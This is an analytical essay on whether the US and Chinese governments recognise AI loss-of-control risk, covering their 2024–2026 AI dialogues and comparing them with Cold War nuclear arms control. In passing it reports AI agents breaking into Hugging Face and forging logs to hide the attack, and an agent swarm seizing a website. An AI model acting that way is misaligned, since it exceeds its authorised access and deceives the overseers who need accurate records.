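David Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning large companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company with many custom models can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint and questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Both are reasonable objections to a badly written law. Congress could address much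 of the first objection by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, and some of the second by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

A harder problem is that Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, the United States would lose about six months of its seven-month lead over two generations of models. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models in the meantime. American companies could therefore observe Amodei's waiting period for a while, but they couldn't repeat it many times unless Chinese companies also waited.

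Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead allows. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he worries about authoritarian states.

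## Whether both governments see the danger, and what they have agreed

American developers could wait longer between models without falling behind if Chinese developers waited too. Only the two governments can arrange that, and they will try only if they are worried enough about the danger. If one government is much less worried than the other, its choice will probably decide the outcome for both.

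It also matters which danger they have in mind. An official who talks about the risks of AI may be thinking of:

- Misuse. Someone uses AI to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon.
- Accidents. An AI system does damage that nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- Extinction. AI systems escape human control for good and perhaps kill everyone.

A government that fears misuse wants to keep powerful models away from terrorists, which it can do while building even more powerful models for itself. A government that fears accidents wants tests, warnings and a person in charge. Fear of extinction, by contrast, gives a government a strong reason to limit what its own best developers build.

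### What Chinese officials say

For some years, Chinese official documents have mentioned loss of control over AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covered mostly ordinary risks, such as biased data, but also warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In late August 2026, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks" (Chen, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Reuters, 2026).

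Xi Jinping has been less specific. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the White House in September, he said the two countries should work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). In Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

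The phrase about human control comes closest to expressing a fear of losing that control. But it could also mean that a soldier should supervise a weapon, or that a chatbot should say only what the authorities allow.

Chinese foreign policy experts seem open to discussing the larger danger. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a Concordia AI newsletter published after the May summit, summarizes what several of them wrote at the time. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They thought only China and the United States could lead a response. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) worried that one country might mistake another's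 malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

But these experts treat loss of control as one danger among many, alongside fraud and deepfakes. None of the proposals in the newsletter would limit how capable AI becomes. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, and several colleagues joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A model that trained itself entirely, as Z.ai hopes its next one will, might cross that line. Chinese researchers have also been doing more technical safety work. Concordia AI's 2025 survey found they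 were publishing more than twice as many papers on frontier AI safety as a year earlier.

These scientists don't speak for all their colleagues, since other prominent Chinese experts rejected American calls for a slowdown in early December.

### What China has done

Warnings are easy to issue, so what a government gives up is better evidence of what it believes. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities and test them before offering them to the public. These requirements take companies time and money to meet, and they show that Beijing can restrain companies when it wants to. But the tests mostly cover the models' output, especially on politics, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

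Around the time the regulator warned of extreme risks, China signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 countries that discourages rules written specifically for AI. The United States had promoted the agreement, which Chen calls a rare case of the two countries agreeing on technology policy.

At about the same time, a blog linked to Chinese state media criticized Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. This demand fits Chinese experts' suspicion that Americans want to contain China. It is also compatible with a limit that binds both countries, though nobody in the Chinese government seems to have proposed one.

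### What the White House fears

American officials have talked mostly about misuse. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists. By September, the United States also wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. Chen reports that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

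The list grew in late September, when Bessent said future discussions could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). So at least one senior American official takes loss of control seriously enough to put it on a diplomatic agenda. He seems to be thinking more of something like the Hugging Face attack, which people could contain, than of the end of humanity.

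President Trump's view is less clear. On the morning of his September talks with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters that the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). At the same press conference, he returned to a theme from September, saying "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The two statements are compatible, but someone who thought the technology might kill everyone would probably not describe building it first as winning.

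American policy has also required little of American companies. In June, Trump signed an order that set up government reviews of new models' cyber abilities before release, but companies can ignore the reviews, and by early September his administration had not published the criteria. The White House accord is voluntary too. Washington's costliest step in November was the rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies. It cost American chipmakers and cloud providers some business, which shows that the administration fears falling behind China, but the rule does not limit what American companies may build.

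### Congress and the public

A few members of Congress fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on lawmakers in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Senator Sanders has also proposed a ban.

US senators who worry about the dangers of AI don't always support talks with China. In 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to let the government test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. But when Semafor asked senators in May 2026 about a channel for AI talks with China, Blumenthal doubted that Beijing could be trusted and said, "I don't see the path right now." James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks and wanted "some kind of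 international agreement" because he thought AI threatened the culture of both countries. That is a real worry, but it isn't a reason to stop building AI.

Polls show that Americans want both caution on AI and a lead over other countries. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. About four in five also thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about rules combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft could have said yes.

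In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned the same year, which addressed the danger more directly, 64% of Americans thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, and people who agree with a statement in a survey may not care enough about it to change their vote. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties showed that they opposed the unlimited building of data centers, though according to KJZZ, complaints about data centers concern the environment and noise.

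### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

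The one commitment came six months later, in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement about the dangers of AI to national security. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so even this seemingly uncontroversial statement took a lot of work. An agreement that required either side to give something up would presumably take far more.

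The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the software that informs it. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends retaliation, a president with six minutes to respond still makes the decision, but almost everything he knows about the attack comes from the system. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two countries therefore need to agree on red lines within those systems. A text from Tsinghua CISS adds that the two countries should also consider the benefits of using AI in them.

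### Beijing, May 2026

After the Lima statement, the two governments did not formally discuss the risks of AI again until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

China confirmed the dialogue on May 19 but did not say what it would cover. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as the two countries' shared worry. That is a natural place to begin, since both governments lose if a gang gets a powerful model and neither has to slow its AI development to prevent it. But China's leading developers release open-weight models, which gangs can download. A serious attempt to keep powerful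 models from criminals would therefore burden China much more than the United States, whose best models are closed.

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend of September 19 and described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Chen's sources say Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks and wanted them to be a major result of the next summit, so those officials were not obviously to blame for the delay.

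### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government then published a list of what the two leaders had agreed on. Axios covered the American list in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). AI is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

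The two lists match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. But the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said the next meeting would take place by November, while China said it would be in November.

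These differences hardly matter, but neither government explained what counts as an incident, which is a more serious problem. In spring 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. It isn't clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing, or how quickly, if the website had been Chinese. By November 17, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

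A government also can't report an attack it doesn't know about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to cover their tracks. Unless companies detect such attacks quickly and must report them to their governments, a warning may come too late to help the other country much.

Even so, a working channel could prevent a disaster. If runaway agents from an American company shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese leaders might think the American government had ordered it. A researcher at Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could easily misread such incidents as deliberate escalation because they already distrust each other deeply. A phone call from Washington might not convince Beijing that the shutdown was an accident, but it would be better than saying nothing.

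### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent described what he wanted from the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differ.

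Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. There are three differing accounts of what they did about AI.

Bessent gave the most ambitious account the next day, in a television interview. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and then said that no major operation should start without a human involved. A drone that chose its own targets in an operation a general had ordered would break the first version but might satisfy the last.

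China's account, in Xinhua, contains no military agreement. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but Xinhua doesn't report that Trump agreed to anything on AI. It also doesn't mention a session of the new AI dialogue, though one was due that month. VOA notes that neither government included the military agreement in a written statement after the talks. Bessent's account may be accurate, but a promise that only one side has mentioned, and only on television, would be easy to forget.

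In his speech to the APEC leaders on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He added that the United States would not let that happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people would have to manage carefully. On November 20, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when they would be negotiated.

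The speech and the announcement don't necessarily conflict. Trump objects to rules that many countries make together, but he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". Speaker Johnson has drawn a similar distinction. China officially prefers rules made by many countries. In September its foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue with Washington but said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. The two governments could still make a deal, since they agreed to their September measures without the UN, but Chinese leaders would have to explain to poorer countries why those countries were left out.

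Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have a lot to discuss besides AI, because their tariff truce runs only until January 10 and they haven't completed their planned tariff cuts.

### How far the agreements go

The table places each result on the scale from talks to a pause.

| Result | Kind of agreement | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Talks | Each side's description |
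| **Nuclear weapons statement, November 2024** | Banned use | An affirmation by both leaders |
| **AI dialogue, announced in May and September 2026** | Talks | Both governments' announcements |
| **Warnings about incidents, September 2026** | Incident channel | Both governments' lists, with no definition of an incident |
| **Exchange of testing methods, November 2026** | Shared testing, if it happens | A speech by Bessent before the summit |
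| **Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026** | Banned use | An interview with Bessent |
| **Joint guardrails, November 2026** | Unknown | A remark by Trump |

None of these commitments limits how capable either country may make its AI. The two bans are fairly high on the scale, but neither includes a way to check compliance, and a general who let software choose targets could easily deny it. The two governments have put the least in writing about the military promise, which would require the most from them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. That aim gives an army a motive to reduce a person's role to pressing a button.

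Shared testing would be the most useful addition, because it could change what the governments believe. If American and Chinese experts ran the same test and both saw a model try to escape, each government would know that the other had seen it too. But the governments would first have to agree on a test. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment methods that the United States had designed alone. Military officials in both countries may also resist revealing what their side can do.

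### First steps or substitutes

Optimists see these agreements as a first step toward larger ones. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chen that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. They also learn whether it keeps minor commitments, which helps them judge whether to rely on it in a larger agreement.

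Each of the three summits in one year added something, if only on paper, and unofficial contacts have continued alongside them. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, has been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. In late August, a mix of officials and outside experts from the two countries discussed AI guardrails in Beijing.

Pessimists see the agreements as a way to look responsible without accepting any limits. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent more or less confirmed this in the interview about the military agreement, when he said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Tsinghua CISS criticizes both governments. It notes that China has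 not publicly set out clear goals for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda, and it fears that strategic competition will overshadow the talks.

The history so far somewhat supports the pessimists. The Geneva talks were also meant to be a first step, but for two years they led to nothing except one sentence about nuclear weapons. By then the technology had changed a great deal, and the two governments were roughly back where they had started, with an agreement to talk.

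But the talks probably haven't prevented stronger limits, because neither government was about to impose any. Trump opposed guardrails before he agreed to the dialogue, and China was signing principles against AI rules. The talks could still do some harm if they persuade legislators or the public that somebody is dealing with the problem, but that harm seems small compared with the chance of avoiding a war over a misunderstood accident.

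Observers can help tell the two readings apart by watching whether the commitments become more demanding. The incident channel will be more than a gesture if companies have to report to it and a government uses it to admit something embarrassing. The joint guardrails will matter if they require a developer in each country to do something it would rather not do, or to stop something it would rather continue. If the G20 meeting produces only another agreement to keep talking, the pessimists will look closer to right.

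### What recognition would look like

Statements alone are weak evidence that a government recognizes existential risk from AI. Presidents can say that AI must stay under human control without changing any budget or law. Even a statement that AI might cause human extinction would prove little by itself. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed one in 2023, and their companies kept building more capable models.

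A government's refusal to stop its own AI developers unilaterally doesn't show that its leaders dismiss the danger. Even a terrified government may race if it expects its rival to.

A fairer test is whether a government does what a frightened government would do even while racing. It would find out which of its companies were training the most capable models and require them to report accidents. It would pay for ways to verify a pause, since it would need them as soon as its rival was willing to talk. It could do all of this without giving up much of a lead. It would also publicly offer to limit its own frontier developers if the other country verifiably did the same, and name the inspections it would accept. A government that was sure of a refusal could make such an offer cynically, but bluffing with specific terms is risky because the rival might say yes.

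Neither government has publicly made that offer. China has come a little closer in words, with official warnings about loss of control and a state-linked demand that any limits apply to both countries. US companies have disclosed their accidents and Bessent has put runaway agents on the agenda, which brings the United States a little closer in practice. On the public record, both governments fear misuse and accidents, and parts of both have begun to worry about losing control. Neither yet acts as though it thinks the race could end in extinction.

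## Where the comparison with nuclear arms control holds

From 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and within about fifteen years each could destroy the other. Washington and Moscow made several agreements about this danger between 1963 and 2010. Their record is the best available test of whether a shared danger leads enemies to agree.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. The definition doesn't require the two sides to trust each other, or even to reduce their weapons. So an emergency phone line qualifies as arms control, and the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September comes close to qualifying.

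The table lists the main nuclear agreements, with the years counted from the first atomic test in July 1945.

| Agreement | Years after the first bomb | What the parties would give up | How they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed)** | 1 | National control of uranium and nuclear plants, and eventually America's bombs | An international authority with its own inspectors |
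| **Hotline, 1963** | 18 | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| **Partial test ban, 1963** | 18 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers and satellites |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968** | 23 | For countries without nuclear weapons, the right to acquire them | International inspectors at nuclear sites |
| **SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972** | 27 | Additional missile launchers and nationwide missile defenses | Satellites |
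| **INF Treaty, 1987** | 42 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site, including at factory gates |
| **START I, 1991** | 46 | Long-range warheads above 6,000 each | On-site inspections and exchanges of data |
| **New START, 2010** | 65 | Deployed long-range warheads above 1,550 each | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data |

### An early offer

The first proposal for nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. American officials knew that other countries would learn to build the bomb and that there was no good defense against it. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would control every dangerous step in making nuclear material, from mining onward, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United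 States would give up its bombs, of which it then had about nine.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying their bombs first and working out controls afterwards. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm in return for a promise. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

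Any offer might have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash program. But 1946 was more like today's AI race than any later point in the Cold War, because the technology was new and one country was ahead while the other hurried to catch up. A follower has good reason to distrust a plan that leaves the leader's advantage in place until the last step. That is a problem for Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by having both countries stop at once.

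### What a crisis can do

For the next 17 years the superpowers put no limits on their weapons. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to war. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. One long message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded.

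The two governments set up the hotline, a direct teletype link, in June 1963 and signed the test ban in August. The crisis explains much of the timing, but diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and already knew where they disagreed. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would allow three at most. So the negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from a distance, and finished the treaty in ten days.

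*Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what happens next. The test ban fits this view well. Friedman's view is also a reason to work on AI agreements, and ways to verify them, before either government wants one.

The disaster behind Jeremie Harris's phrase "AI Chernobyl" led to an international rule on reporting accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. Trump and Xi's incident channel lacks such a rule. A bad enough AI accident might produce one quickly, but too late to ensure a timely warning about that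 accident.

Other crises have delayed or prevented agreements. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed talks on limiting missiles by more than a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any chance that the US Senate would approve a second SALT treaty. Neither invasion was about nuclear danger, as the crises that helped were. An accident with AI agents might therefore bring the United States and China together, but a clash over Taiwan would probably drive them apart. Even the Cuban missile crisis had mixed effects, because it left the Soviet Union determined never to be so outgunned again.

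### Two powers first, then the others

In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Soviet Union disliked that prospect as much as the United States did, and it especially feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 the two enemies put forward identical drafts of what became the NPT. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons would not acquire them and would accept inspections. In return they would get help with civilian nuclear power, and the countries with nuclear weapons would promise to negotiate disarmament.

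Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. China called the 1963 test ban a fraud, tested its first bomb the following year, and didn't join the NPT until 1992. So two powers can begin an agreement and bring in most other countries, but a determined outsider may take decades to join or may never join.

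In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share high stakes. A pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions.

The NPT also relies on a scarce ingredient that inspectors can count. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. A country that can design a bomb still can't build one without this material, which takes large, specialized plants to produce. Advanced chips could play the same role in an AI agreement, and the MIRI draft and Plan A both start by counting them.

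### Limits before cuts

By the late 1960s, each superpower worried about the other's plans for missile defense. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, both agreed to remain almost defenseless against missiles by limiting themselves to two small defensive sites each (later one). Plan A applies the same logic by placing each country's data centers within the other's reach.

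SALT I, signed on the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither side had to let in inspectors, because each could count the other's silos with satellites, which had already disproved the missile gap. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

But the freeze covered launchers and not warheads, so both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 40,000 in 1986. An AI agreement that limited the number of data centers but not the power of their chips would have the same flaw.

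Actual cuts in nuclear weapons came later. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States deployed missiles in Europe that could destroy cities within minutes of launch. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this statement with helping to create the conditions for the treaties that followed. The two men discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether at Reykjavik in October 1986, but they disagreed over Reagan's plans for missile defense.

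Fourteen months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, so the side with more gave up more. For 13 years, each country could keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had regarded such inspections as legalized spying. Chinese or American objections to AI inspections may therefore not be permanent, though it took a very unusual leader to drop the Soviet ones.

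The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000, including retired warheads waiting to be taken apart. Treaties explain only part of the fall. In 1991, with the Cold War ending, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The deepest cuts came when the two countries were hardly enemies any more, so they are weaker evidence of what rivals will do.

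### Reasons to doubt the precedent

A sceptic can read the same history as a failure. The danger was obvious from 1945, yet the first limit of any kind came 18 years later, and the number of warheads kept rising for 41 years. People who expect superintelligence within five or ten years can't wait that long. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty look reasonable on this record, since governments that were frightened of nuclear war went on building the weapons.

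Sceptics also point out that the treaties often banned things neither side much wanted. After the test ban, both countries tested underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The United States closed its one missile defense site in 1976, within months of finishing it, because it cost a lot and would have stopped few Soviet missiles. A 1971 treaty banned nuclear weapons from the seabed, where nobody had serious plans to put them.

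This objection is partly right, but such agreements are more useful than it implies. In a trust dilemma, a country may build a weapon it doesn't want, and an agreement lets both sides stop. If neither Washington nor Beijing wants a superintelligence it can't control, a ban on building one would be more like the ABM Treaty than like disarmament. But both may want a superintelligence they *can* control, and each may think it will succeed in building one.

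Nobody can say how many warheads there would have been without the treaties. The safest conclusion is that shared danger made agreement possible, but that it came slowly and the early agreements required very little.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Its limits included a cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. The treaty had already weakened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

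Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but never took it up, according to Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026), citing Reuters. The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now impossible without China, because its nuclear force was large and growing fast. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes the remark and criticizes the policy.

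American and Russian negotiators agreed that week on the need to start talks soon, and American officials met separately with the Russians and the Chinese in Geneva later that month. Ten months later, the United States was still not negotiating a successor with either country, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. The resulting text, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It gives no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

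The Eurasia Review opinion article *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026) is more hopeful, because the three leaders had never before sat at one table. It proposes a fair test of whether they name negotiators at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Arms Control Association is less impressed. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and in 2022 all five made a stronger statement than the one from Shenzhen.

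New START lapsed while the nuclear danger remained, because Washington had decided that a deal between two countries no longer covered that danger when a third was catching up. The same could happen to an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed to a pause but failed to bring in other countries, a strong developer emerging elsewhere would give either of them a reason, or an excuse, to leave.

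New START and its predecessor together lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* cites both as precedents for the collapse of an AI agreement. These precedents are a problem for the MIRI draft, which proposes an open-ended halt.

The least demanding agreements have survived best. The United States and Russia still carry out many of their Cold War measures for reducing the risk of an accidental war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Each country has a 24-hour center for exchanging warnings. On September 11, 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that the heightened alert of US forces was not aimed at Russia. A similar channel for AI incidents might prove just as durable, but it wouldn't slow either the United States or China in developing advanced AI.

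### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China, the other party to any AI agreement, has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. On the day New START expired, China's foreign ministry said it regretted the treaty's end but that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026)).

China's main reason for staying out of nuclear arms talks is that its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny. The American and Russian figures exclude retired warheads, which would bring each total above 5,000. A freeze would make the gap permanent. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State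 Council Information Office, says the countries with the largest arsenals should make drastic cuts first. It says all nuclear powers should then join talks "when conditions are ripe", but it doesn't specify how deep the cuts must be.

Washington points instead to the growth of China's arsenal. Estimates of its size have at least doubled since 2020, and it has been growing by about 100 warheads a year. That growth is hard to reconcile with the white paper's claim that China keeps only the minimum it needs, although at that rate China would take about 31 years to match today's American stockpile.

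Another reason is secrecy. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force must be able to survive an attack and strike back. Portal Obronny explains that a small force depends on the enemy not knowing exactly where it is, and that inspections could give away targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of problem makes arms control rare. A better offer from Washington wouldn't remove China's objection to inspections, because the objection follows from its military doctrine. Beijing also says the United States undermined earlier agreements by withdrawing from the ABM and INF treaties, and that American missile defenses threaten China's ability to retaliate.

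Politics also gets in the way of arms control. American and Chinese officials began talks in November 2023, but China broke them off in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026, Trump said he had presented Xi with a "denuclearization" proposal and received "a very positive response". But the Chinese foreign minister's account of Trump's visit didn't mention nuclear arms control, as Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Some of the presidents' latest promises on AI have the same weakness, because they appear only in American accounts.

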